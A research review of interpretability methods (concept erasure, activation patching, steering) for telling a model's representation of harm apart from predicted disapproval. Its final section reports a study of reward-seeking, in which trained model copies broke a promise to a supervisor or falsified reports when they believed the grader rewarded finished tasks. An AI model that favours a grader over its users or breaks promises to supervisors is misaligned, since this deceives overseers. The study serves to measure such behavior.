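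Accuracy on contradictions nevertheless fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data given to the eraser. On two tasks with tweets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words and the eraser had to remove sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80 percent of sentences, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before erasure.

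Someone who applied the behavioral test to these classifiers would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had been using negation, gender or length. It is easy to make the same mistake with the right-hand column of the first table. If erasing disapproval makes a model worse at questions about harm, the projection may have damaged the model's representation of harm directly, even if the model wasn't using disapproval to answer them.

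Kumar and colleagues did not test LEACE, which came later and uses no probe. LEACE avoids the many rounds of projection, but the worked example shows that it can still hide a correlated concept.

### Overall guardedness and guardedness within groups

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) proves that a better formula can't fix this. Global guardedness means that no linear probe can detect disapproval across the whole set of texts. Conditional guardedness means that no linear probe can detect it within the harmful texts alone or within the harmless texts alone. If harm and disapproval are associated, edited activations that have both properties can't contain a linear harm signal.

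The invented numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose a linear score tracks harm and, once harm is known, its average does not depend on disapproval. Its average is then *g*₁ for harmful texts and *g*₀ for harmless ones, whether or not people condemn them. Of the condemned texts, 98 percent are harmful, so their average score is 0.98*g*₁ + 0.02*g*₀. Of the texts that are not condemned, 2 percent are harmful, so their average score is 0.02*g*₁ + 0.98*g*₀. The difference is 0.96(*g*₁ − *g*₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if *g*₁ equals *g*₀, and then the average score carries no information about harm.

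The number 0.96 in this calculation is what the paper calls β, the share of condemned texts that are harmful minus the share of other texts that are. It also determines how well someone could guess disapproval if told only whether a text is harmful. The best possible AUROC is

1/2 + |β|/2

which is 0.98 here. If the activations reveal nothing about disapproval beyond what harm reveals, no probe can exceed this ceiling. A higher score therefore shows that some separate information about disapproval remains. A lower score doesn't show that it has gone, because an eraser can scramble the comparison between harmful and harmless texts while leaving disapproval readable within each group.

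An erasure of disapproval can succeed even if a probe can still predict disapproval on ordinary stories. If a model represented harm perfectly and disapproval not at all, the probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.98 by using harm alone. Erasing until the AUROC falls to 0.5 would therefore remove the harm concept too.

The paper tests the theory on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The property to preserve was a collapsed lung and the one to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without, so β was 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. These figures come from a model trained on X-rays:

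| AUROC | Before erasure | After LEACE | After conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, even the best probe scored below the ceiling. The erasure therefore passed both standard checks, but the tube was still fairly easy to detect among images with the same diagnosis.

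The first two rows matter more for harm. Erasing the tube made a collapsed lung much harder for a linear probe to detect, but a small neural network could still recover most of the information. The linear probe did worst where the worked example predicts, and 73 percent of its loss came from comparing images that differed in both properties. It also became worse at detecting treated collapsed lungs than untreated ones. The equivalent error with the pond stories would be to miss the harm only when the neighbours are furious.

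The paper repeated the tests on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. The association between paired attributes was usually weak, though it reached 0.68 for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, linear probes for the erased attribute scored about 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but small neural networks still scored 0.86 to 0.90. Among photographs with the same value of the other attribute, at least 91 percent of the erased attribute's readability above chance remained.

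Most of that leftover information was nonlinear, so the theorem explains only a modest part of it. A linear probe for one of the image models averaged 0.58 within groups, and 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of pairs. The damage to the preserved attribute was small for weakly associated pairs. Harm and disapproval in ordinary stories are probably strongly associated, much more like the tubes and collapsed lungs than most of these attribute pairs.

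### Erasers designed to spare the other concept

The third column of the X-ray table comes from the paper's remedy, task-conditional LEACE. This method calculates the covariance with the tube label separately for images with and without a collapsed lung, rather than across all images, and removes the two resulting directions. In the worked example, this turns (*h*, *d*) into (*h*, 0.96*h*). The harm coordinate is unchanged, and the second coordinate now contains only the part of disapproval that harm predicts.

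On the X-rays, this recovered 76 percent of the accuracy that a linear probe for collapsed lungs had lost. On the faces, it helped mainly with strongly associated pairs, where it removed about two thirds of the loss on comparisons between groups. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant in the paper's planned test after correction for the number of tests.

The method needs enough examples of the rare combinations. Only about a hundred images in each fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and estimating a direction in 768 dimensions depended on them. The eraser's guarantee held only approximately on new images. Ordinary stories have the same shortage, since few describe harm that nobody disapproves of, and those few are needed to estimate the direction along which disapproval varies among harmful texts.

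*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. The method still removes a concept from the whole set of texts, but it also keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label exactly the same. To separate harm from disapproval, one would erase disapproval and preserve the covariance between the activations and the harm label.

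SPLINCE preserves less than it seems to, because it discards the same direction as LEACE and differs only in where it maps what remains. In the worked example, SPLINCE keeps *h* − 0.96*d* and scales it up. The harm coordinate goes from ±1 to ±0.51 in ordinary texts and ±25 in the dissociating ones. The covariance with harm returns to 1, but mostly because a few texts now have very large values. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method, so switching to SPLINCE can't improve a harm probe retrained this way.

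The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE can matter when the rest of the model stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama models with prompts about professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the expectation that a plumber is a man, but keep factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the original Llama 3 8B, moving one unit along their factual scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19. LEACE reduced this to 7.7 and SPLINCE to 13.4, and both removed nearly all of the stereotype effect. In two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE strengthened the factual effect, from 16 to 24 in the smaller one, so it can change the information it is meant to preserve. It also sometimes failed in the middle layers, where researchers often look for harm.

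### What a change in behavior shows

Different erasers can support different conclusions about the same model. *LEACE* repeated one of the amnesic probing experiments, which removes part-of-speech information from BERT. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions and had their largest effect at layer 6, while the LEACE eraser removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. The first result would suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech in the middle of the network, and the second would suggest near the end.

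The paper also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The researchers fitted and applied one eraser at a time, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted on the unedited model may not work. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage wasn't just the result of editing the activations. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between features raised the error to 3.24. The paper notes that using only this eraser would have led the researchers to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

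Moral directions have had less careful tests. Reblitz-Richardson removed each moral foundation's direction from layers of OLMo-2 7B and found that this damaged the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others. Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare this with removing random directions, and says the result therefore doesn't establish that the model uses these particular directions. The study also didn't divide the foundations by harm and disapproval.

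Removing a direction can have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small language model at a point in training when it did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. A direction in its activations distinguished repeated from non-repeated mentions and looked like a possible cause of the errors. If it was, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 32 to 29 percent, and to 23 percent when the researchers subtracted four times as much. A researcher who only checked whether the behavior changed would have taken this as confirmation that the direction caused the errors.

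The erased concept also needs to be one that can sensibly be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, used LEACE only on a task about diseases, where a symptom can be absent. It excluded concepts such as gender and occupation, which change from one value to another but are never absent. The leak story has this difficulty because its owners either condemn Dana or praise her. Making those two cases alike doesn't produce owners who have no opinion. The villagers who shrug at the farmer would make a better comparison.

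### What linear erasure can't reach

Suppose a model represents harm and oddness, the alternative description from the section on correlated data. One coordinate stores harm, *h*, and the other stores oddness, *hd*, which is +1 when the verdict matches the harm and −1 when it doesn't. On balanced stories, neither coordinate is correlated with disapproval, so a linear probe for disapproval fails and there is nothing for LEACE to erase. But multiplying the two coordinates gives disapproval exactly.

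Conditional LEACE handles this case. The second coordinate is the same as disapproval among harmful stories and the opposite among harmless ones, so the method detects and removes it in both groups. Other nonlinear codes could escape both methods. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the activations came about.

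Nonlinear erasers go further, but without a guarantee of that kind. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly trains a small neural network to detect the concept and moves each activation in the direction that makes the concept harder to detect. It retrains the network from scratch every eight rounds, since each edit can expose information that the previous network didn't use. It also restricts every step to directions in which the activations of similar natural texts vary, on the assumption that moving an activation far from anything a real text would produce is likely to damage other concepts. Across 13 language models and a large set of image tasks, adding these restricted steps to earlier erasers generally removed more of the concept for the same damage elsewhere.

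The restriction is useful in behavioral tests, where a harm coordinate of 25 may make a model behave strangely just because no text has ever produced such a value. Avitan and colleagues also note that Obliviator, a competing nonlinear eraser, can return vectors with a different number of dimensions from the originals, which can't be put back into the model.

### A sounder protocol

Several of these problems disappear if harm and disapproval are uncorrelated in the stories used to fit the eraser. β is then zero, so the theorem no longer rules out having both kinds of guardedness. Nobody seems to have run such a test on harm and predicted disapproval. The following procedure combines the published remedies with some extra steps.

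1. **Fit on balanced cells.** Use equal numbers of stories from all four cells and include mild cases in each. Keep whole families and topics aside for testing.

2. **Erase within groups.** To erase disapproval, remove the directions along which it varies among the harmful stories and among the harmless ones. A few hundred stories are enough to test a probe but not to fit this eraser. By a rough formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the squared gap between the averages that remains on new data is about (*k* − 1)/(*np*(1 − *p*)), for activations with *k* numbers and a group of *n* stories, of which a share *p* are condemned. (The units are the spread within each group.) With 4,096 numbers and 500 stories, half of them condemned, this is about 33. Reducing it to 0.4 would take about 40,000 stories per group. A real probe would have trouble finding all of this leftover signal, but a held-out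 test is still essential.

3. **Check that disapproval has gone.** Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations and test them separately on harmful and harmless stories. Scores should be close to 0.5 in each group. On ordinary stories, expect a score up to the ceiling instead.

4. **Look for harm.** Train new linear and nonlinear harm probes on the same activations. Report their scores for each cell, since an overall figure could hide a loss among the condemned harms.

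5. **Reverse the roles.** Erase harm within the condemned stories and within the accepted ones, then look for disapproval.

6. **Test the eraser on a classifier that should be immune.** Following Kumar and colleagues, train a harm classifier only on stories with the same level of disapproval. If erasing disapproval makes this classifier worse, the eraser is damaging harm.

7. **Remove something else for comparison.** Erase the same number of random directions, using many random draws. Because random directions may carry little of the activations' variation, also erase an unrelated concept, such as tense, that changes the activations by a similar amount.

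8. **Measure behavior with both questions.** Put the edited activations back at every token and every layer, fitting the erasers in order. Ask the model who is worse off and, separately, whether the named judge would condemn the act.

The second question in the last step is a check on the first. If the model still predicts the judge's verdict correctly, the eraser has missed whatever the model uses to predict disapproval, and unchanged answers about harm are very weak evidence that the two concepts are separate. If the model can no longer predict the verdict but still identifies who is worse off, and the reversed test gives the opposite pattern, that would be good evidence that the model can use the two concepts separately. If both answers fail in both the original and reversed tests, on balanced stories and with harmless controls, a blend of the two concepts is a much more plausible explanation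 than it would be after the same failures on ordinary text.

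## Patching and steering experiments on moral verdicts

Erasure removes a concept wherever the method detects it, whereas activation patching tests one component at a time. Nobody seems to have used patching to separate harm from predicted disapproval. The closest experiment is by Liga and colleagues, published in November 2026. They asked whether models have special components for moral judgment or use the same ones to judge cruel, rude and careless acts. People often disapprove of rudeness that leaves nobody worse off, so the results are also relevant to separating harm from disapproval.

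### Phrases, prompts and models

The 227 pairs of phrases that passed the annotators' ratings are of six kinds.

| Kind | Pairs | Better version / worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (the actor's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
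| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (the quality of reasoning or evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive (nobody's conduct is judged) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the four other kinds of norm an average of 0.2. The rating form defined "moral" as effects on other people, so these ratings come close to measuring harm to others.

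Each model continued a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". In the main prompts, two sentences preceded the phrase, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. Half of these prompts ended in "is morally" and half in just "is". The score was the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". A model's preference on a pair was the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

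Liga and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families: seven base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts. All are small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every pair, the researchers copied the output of each attention head in turn from the better version into the worse one and recorded the change in the score.

### How a component can look more moral than it is

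An earlier search for "moral" heads used an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral ones, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, significantly so for 442 of the 512, and the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large. A researcher who tested only one head would probably have called it "moral" without learning that most of the others would pass the same test.

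To correct for this, they divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / sum of |effect| over all heads

If copying one head changes the score by 0.03 and the changes from all the heads add up to 0.60, that head's share of the total is 5 percent. The top head in Llama-3.2-1B had 4.6 times as much effect on moral pairs as on neutral ones, but its share was only 2.4 times as large.

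The older moral and neutral prompts also had different endings, which made the results of the search for SAE features misleading. Moral prompts and prompts about other norms ended in "is morally", while most neutral prompts ended in "is typically". Far more features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones than from prompts about other norms, so the features seemed to represent norms in general. Liga and colleagues swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activation of 91 of these features.

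| | Ends in "is morally" | Ends in "is typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral phrases** | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| **Neutral phrases** | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features mostly detected how a phrase ended. They activated strongly on a phrase about the weather that ended in "morally" and hardly at all on a phrase about stealing that ended in "typically".

Testing components on the same pairs used to choose them also exaggerates their specificity, because some scored highly on those pairs by luck. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, removing features chosen for responding differently to moral pairs lowered the model's moral preference by 0.10. When the researchers chose the features on half of the pairs and tested their removal on the other half, the drop was 0.054.

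Any two groups of phrases will use the heads slightly differently, so even in a fair test on new pairs, a slight advantage for moral pairs could easily be mistaken for evidence of moral heads. Liga and colleagues therefore also ran the selection in reverse. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on the other norms. Ten heads chosen on the other norms favoured those norms by a factor of 1.01.

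All of this would apply to a search for harm heads. If the harmful stories were more dramatic than the harmless ones, most heads would have larger effects on the harmful ones. If only the harmful stories ended with a question about injuries, a feature for that question could be mistaken for a feature for harm.

### The same heads for every norm

For the main test, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that had most favoured moral pairs in the older search, and measured their share on the new pairs. They call these ten heads the located heads.

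With "morally" in the prompt, the share on moral pairs was 1.00 times the share on the other norms (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without "morally" it was 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. Compared with etiquette alone, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.94, and both intervals included 1. The heads that help produce a verdict on mocking a child are therefore about as important for a verdict on avoiding one's host.

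A small preference for moral pairs appeared when the researchers removed the two opening sentences and kept "morally", with a ratio of 1.12. But replacing "morally" with "socially" still gave 1.08, so most of this preference doesn't depend on a moral word.

Copying a head's output shows that the head can change the answer, but not that the model depends on the head. The researchers replaced the output of all ten located heads with its average over many prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23 percent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 percent on the other norms. Without the word, the figures were 18 and 21 percent. Random sets of ten heads removed about 1 percent on average. In 10 of the 14 models, the located heads removed more of the moral preference than any of 20 random sets.

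Removing the heads also affected verdicts on text that the researchers hadn't written. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS collection, it reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. The effect was less reliable when a model had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of producing a word like "good" or "wrong". In that test, removing the heads had a larger effect on moral pairs than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models. Part of what these heads do may therefore be specific to verdicts expressed in such words.

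Steering gave a similar result. Liga and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of pairs about morality and other norms, then added this average to the activations on new prompts three quarters of the way through the network. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, other norm and descriptive phrases. Directions computed from the moral pairs alone and from the other norm pairs alone had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. The direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as similar, at 0.62 to 0.88.

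A direction that makes the model rate both a harvest and a theft more favourably can't be specific to disapproval and is unlikely to be specific to harm. The simplest explanation is that it makes favourable words more likely. The experiments with planted concepts had the same problem, since steering one concept also changed others.

### What the SAE features respond to

On the new pairs, the features from the older search again mostly responded to the word "morally". In all 14 SAEs, which were trained on seven of the models, descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" activated these features at least 70 percent as strongly as moral phrases did. When moral phrases ended in just "is" instead of "is morally", the activation fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its original level.

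In the SAEs from deeper layers, ending the prompt with "socially" produced about half as much activation as ending it with "morally", and "logically" produced about a third. The word's position mattered too, since opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly more activation than leaving the word out. A researcher who inspected only prompts ending in "morally" and called these "morality features" would have mistaken a response to the question's wording for a response to the act.

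Liga and colleagues searched again using the new pairs and found features that distinguish moral phrases from other norms. To judge whether there were unusually many, they also counted the features that distinguish two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two. The moral distinction had more features in 12 of the 14 SAEs when the prompt included "morally", but in only three when it didn't. So a feature search for harm could give quite different results depending on whether the prompt mentions harm.

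These SAEs are poorly suited to minimal pairs. They reconstruct each prompt fairly well but mostly lose the small difference between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 SAEs reproduced this difference less accurately than if they had reconstructed both versions identically. The models could therefore have a clear feature for harm or disapproval that these SAEs fail to capture.

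### The models still distinguish the norms

The models still identified which kind of norm applied. Given five example sentences followed by a phrase ending in "is a matter of", they ranked the words for the annotators' category highest among the five standards 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

The information was also present when the prompt didn't require it. A classifier trained on what the located heads add to the hidden state identified the category in 83 percent of cases without "morally" in the prompt. It did equally well with ten random heads, so the information is widespread and not specific to the located heads.

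To test whether this information affects the verdict, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer which words the model is about to produce. The lens gave them a direction that makes words about morality more likely than words about the other standards. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they removed this direction, reversed it, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. Removing or replacing it lowered the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models. The preference on the other norms fell by about half as much or not at all, and the preference on descriptive pairs barely changed.

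This is fairly good evidence that the category contributes a little to moral verdicts, because the researchers found the direction without using the test pairs and compared its effect with that of directions built from random words. But a set of paired phrases that they call twins shows why the category isn't the same as harm.

In one pair of twins, someone drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first version and their own in the second. The danger is the same kind, but in the first someone else bears it. The models were asked what each phrase is a matter of, and in 84 percent of the twins they gave moral words more probability for the version that affects another person. A classifier trained on the main pairs also ranked that version as more of a moral matter in about 90 percent of the twins. A harm concept in this report's sense should treat the two versions alike. The category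 information may track harm to others, or the stronger disapproval that usually goes with it.

A few hundred neurons in the Llama models behaved more like a harm concept. Liga and colleagues chose neurons that responded differently to moral pairs than to other norms, then replaced each neuron's activity with its average on pairs they hadn't used for selection. In Llama-3.2-1B, without "morally" in the prompt, this lowered the preference on moral pairs by 9 percent and on the other norms by 1 percent. On the twins, it lowered the preference by 5.9 percent when someone else was at risk and 5.4 percent when only the actor was. These neurons seem to affect judgments about danger to anyone, but not about norms in general.

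This is probably the study's best hint, though a weak one, of a component that follows harm more closely than blame. The moral pairs lost significantly more than the other norms in only four models, all from the Llama family. The neurons could be responding to dangerous situations as a topic, and a missing seatbelt is a risk that may not lead to any harm. The researchers also didn't test these neurons on accidents and illnesses, which harm people without giving anyone a reason to object.

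### Mapping the pairs onto the four cells

Liga and colleagues did test the heads on pairs close to that last kind. They had noticed that all 40 descriptive pairs were about things, while the moral and other norm pairs were about people, so they added the 58 pairs about good and bad luck mentioned in the section on test sets, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair.

These pairs can serve as rough examples of harm without disapproval, and the etiquette pairs as rough examples of disapproval without harm. The last two columns show the located heads' share divided by the share of ten random heads.

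| Pairs | Does harm change within the pair? | Does disapproval change? | Without "morally" | With "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Usually | Yes | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Etiquette | Hardly | Yes | about 4.6 | about 5.7 |
| Events that happen to a person | Usually | No | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Things | Not directly | No | 4.0 | 4.6 |

We calculated the etiquette figures by dividing the moral figures by the reported moral-to-etiquette ratios, 0.94 and 0.95. The etiquette figures are based on only the 18 pairs that the annotators confirmed as etiquette.

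The located heads seem to contribute to judgments of good and bad in general, whether the bad thing is an injury, an insult or poor weather for the harvest. If they handled only predicted disapproval, they should matter little for events such as a lost raffle, where nobody has done anything wrong. But without "morally" in the prompt, their share on these events was the same as on the four non-moral norms together (ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.92 to 1.09). If they handled only harm, they should matter much less for etiquette than for moral pairs, and they didn't.

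With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was 1.11 times as large on the non-moral norms as on the events. The word may make the model rely more on disapproval. The difference could also arise because the sentence is strange, since losing a raffle is neither morally right nor morally wrong.

The study did not test this mapping, since nobody rated the pairs for who ends up worse off or for how strongly a named judge would object. The annotators saw little effect on other people in the etiquette pairs, with an average moral rating of 0.3, but a guest who avoids the host might well hurt them. Losing a raffle costs at most the price of a ticket, so that pair mostly contrasts a gain with the lack of one. The pair about getting through the winter with or without a cold is a better example of harm. Three language models, rather than people, checked the 58 pairs. They had agreed well with the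 human annotators on the main pairs, but were more lenient about which pairs to keep.

A more basic problem is that two different models would give the same result. One might represent harm and disapproval separately and pass both through the same heads when it outputs "good" or "bad", while another might have only a single representation of badness. A head's share can't distinguish them, because it measures only how far the head's output moves one score, and that output is a vector that can carry several kinds of information. The classifier that recovered the category from these heads shows that they don't reduce everything to a single number.

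The scoring words make this harder to resolve. "Terrible" and "awful" can describe an event, while "forbidden" and "unjust" usually describe conduct or a rule. Adding their probabilities gives a single measure of badness that does not separate a judgment that someone was hurt from a judgment that someone did wrong.

A sharper patching experiment would ask about harm and predicted disapproval separately. In the leak story from the section on test sets, a researcher could copy one attention head's output from the version where gas settles on the campsite to the version where it settles on the quarry. The researcher would then ask the model whether anyone was hurt and, in a separate run, whether the owners will condemn Dana. The researcher would ask the same two questions after copying the head's output between versions in which the manual requires different things.

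If patching some heads changed only the answer about injuries and patching others changed only the answer about the owners, the model would be using at least partly separate signals. If every head that changed one answer also changed the other, a blend would be more plausible, provided the model answered both questions correctly before patching. Researchers would need to choose the heads on one set of stories and test them on another.

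### Harmfulness and refusal

A separate line of work has distinguished the harmfulness of a request from the model's decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed formatting tokens that cue the model to reply.

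The useful cases were those in which the model mistakenly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. When it accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for other harmful instructions, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other accepted instructions. When it refused a harmless instruction, its activations were closer to those for other harmless instructions at the first position and to those for other refused instructions at the second. The model therefore seemed to encode the harmfulness of an instruction first and its own decision a few tokens later.

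Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", which a simple push towards refusing should not do.

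Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's judgment of harm hadn't changed. But the answer would also stay at "No" if the direction only made that word more likely, whether or not the judgment changed. In their bomb example, adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which supports this explanation. When a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words that express refusal.

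The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but it depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge in the later ones, with similar results in five model families.

None of this separates harm from predicted disapproval, because the two go together in all four kinds of request.

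| Request | Could cause harm | Most people would object | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, accepted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless, refused | No | No | Yes |
| Harmless, accepted | No | No | No |

The middle two columns are identical, so a direction that tracked only people's objections would sort these requests as well as one that tracked harm. It would probably also pass the steering test. If steering led a model to predict that people would condemn a cake recipe, that prediction might well lead it to classify the recipe as harmful and answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This could be because the model represents several kinds of harm, or because the directions combine disapproval with the topic of each category.

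Refusal is probably related to predicted disapproval, since companies train models to refuse what the companies don't want. But a model can predict disapproval and comply anyway, as people do, so refusal isn't a reliable measure of it. Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a model that refuses a harmless request predicts that anyone would object to it.

Adding two kinds of request would help separate harm from predicted disapproval. A landlord might ask for help writing a lawful eviction notice, which would leave the tenant worse off but which many people would accept. Another user might ask how to drain a sacred pond that nobody uses, which would do little harm but which many people would object to. If a harmfulness direction ranked the eviction above the pond, that would suggest it represents harm more than disapproval, and the opposite ranking would suggest the reverse.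 A convincing test would need many such requests, each rated for how much harm it would do and how strongly people would object.

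## Changing the judge while the harm stays the same

Rewriting the manual in the leak story changes the owners' verdict on Dana but not who gets hurt. When only the judge or the judge's standards change, a representation of harm should stay the same, while a representation of the judge's disapproval should change.

If a probe's score changes when only the owners' manual changes, the probe isn't measuring harm alone. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the probe may still be measuring the disapproval of the ordinary reader, whose standards didn't change.

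### Two judges in one story

Suppose the owners and a team of inspectors each have their own manual and judge workers only by it. Each manual says either to shut the valve at night or to open it, and the gas settles on either the campsite or the quarry, which makes eight versions of the story. Dana opens the valve in all of them. The table shows how much an idealized probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, would change.

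| What the probe reads | Owners start to condemn Dana | Inspectors start to condemn Dana | Gas reaches the campsite | Owners start to condemn and inspectors stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Owners' disapproval | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inspectors' disapproval | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of the judges who condemn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even blend of harm and that share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

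The last column describes a swap between two judges who disagree. The swap keeps the amount of condemnation in the story constant, so it helps show whose disapproval a probe detects. But a probe for harm, a probe for general disapproval and a blend of the two would all score 0 on it, so telling them apart also requires the versions in which the judges agree.

### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

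*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this kind of swap to test behavior. Its main judge was the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The study tested whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards when its users or developers want something else.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers about a world in which the grader's preference was real. The documents described what each authority rewards but never how an AI responds, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to copy. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because the model might treat the statement as false, or detect a test and adjust its behavior to what the testers seemed to want.

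Changing one authority's preference wasn't enough. In an early experiment, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which European law favored list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and used comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. They dealt with it by giving the grader and a second authority opposite preferences, then training another copy of the model on the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define the resulting measure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study:

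grader gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

Here *R* is the share of the model's answers that have feature *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing authority. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the opposing authority, and 0 for one that ignores both or gives them equal weight. A rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further, so the researchers often compared log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), instead of rates.

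They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, an older model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The features were three matters of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three authorities. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to whatever its documents described. The growth was clear on short Python exercises but mixed on some other tests.

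The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needed a restricted tool to finish its work, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
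|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, also had a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. By the end of this training run, the model's honesty depended heavily on which authority it thought wanted honesty.

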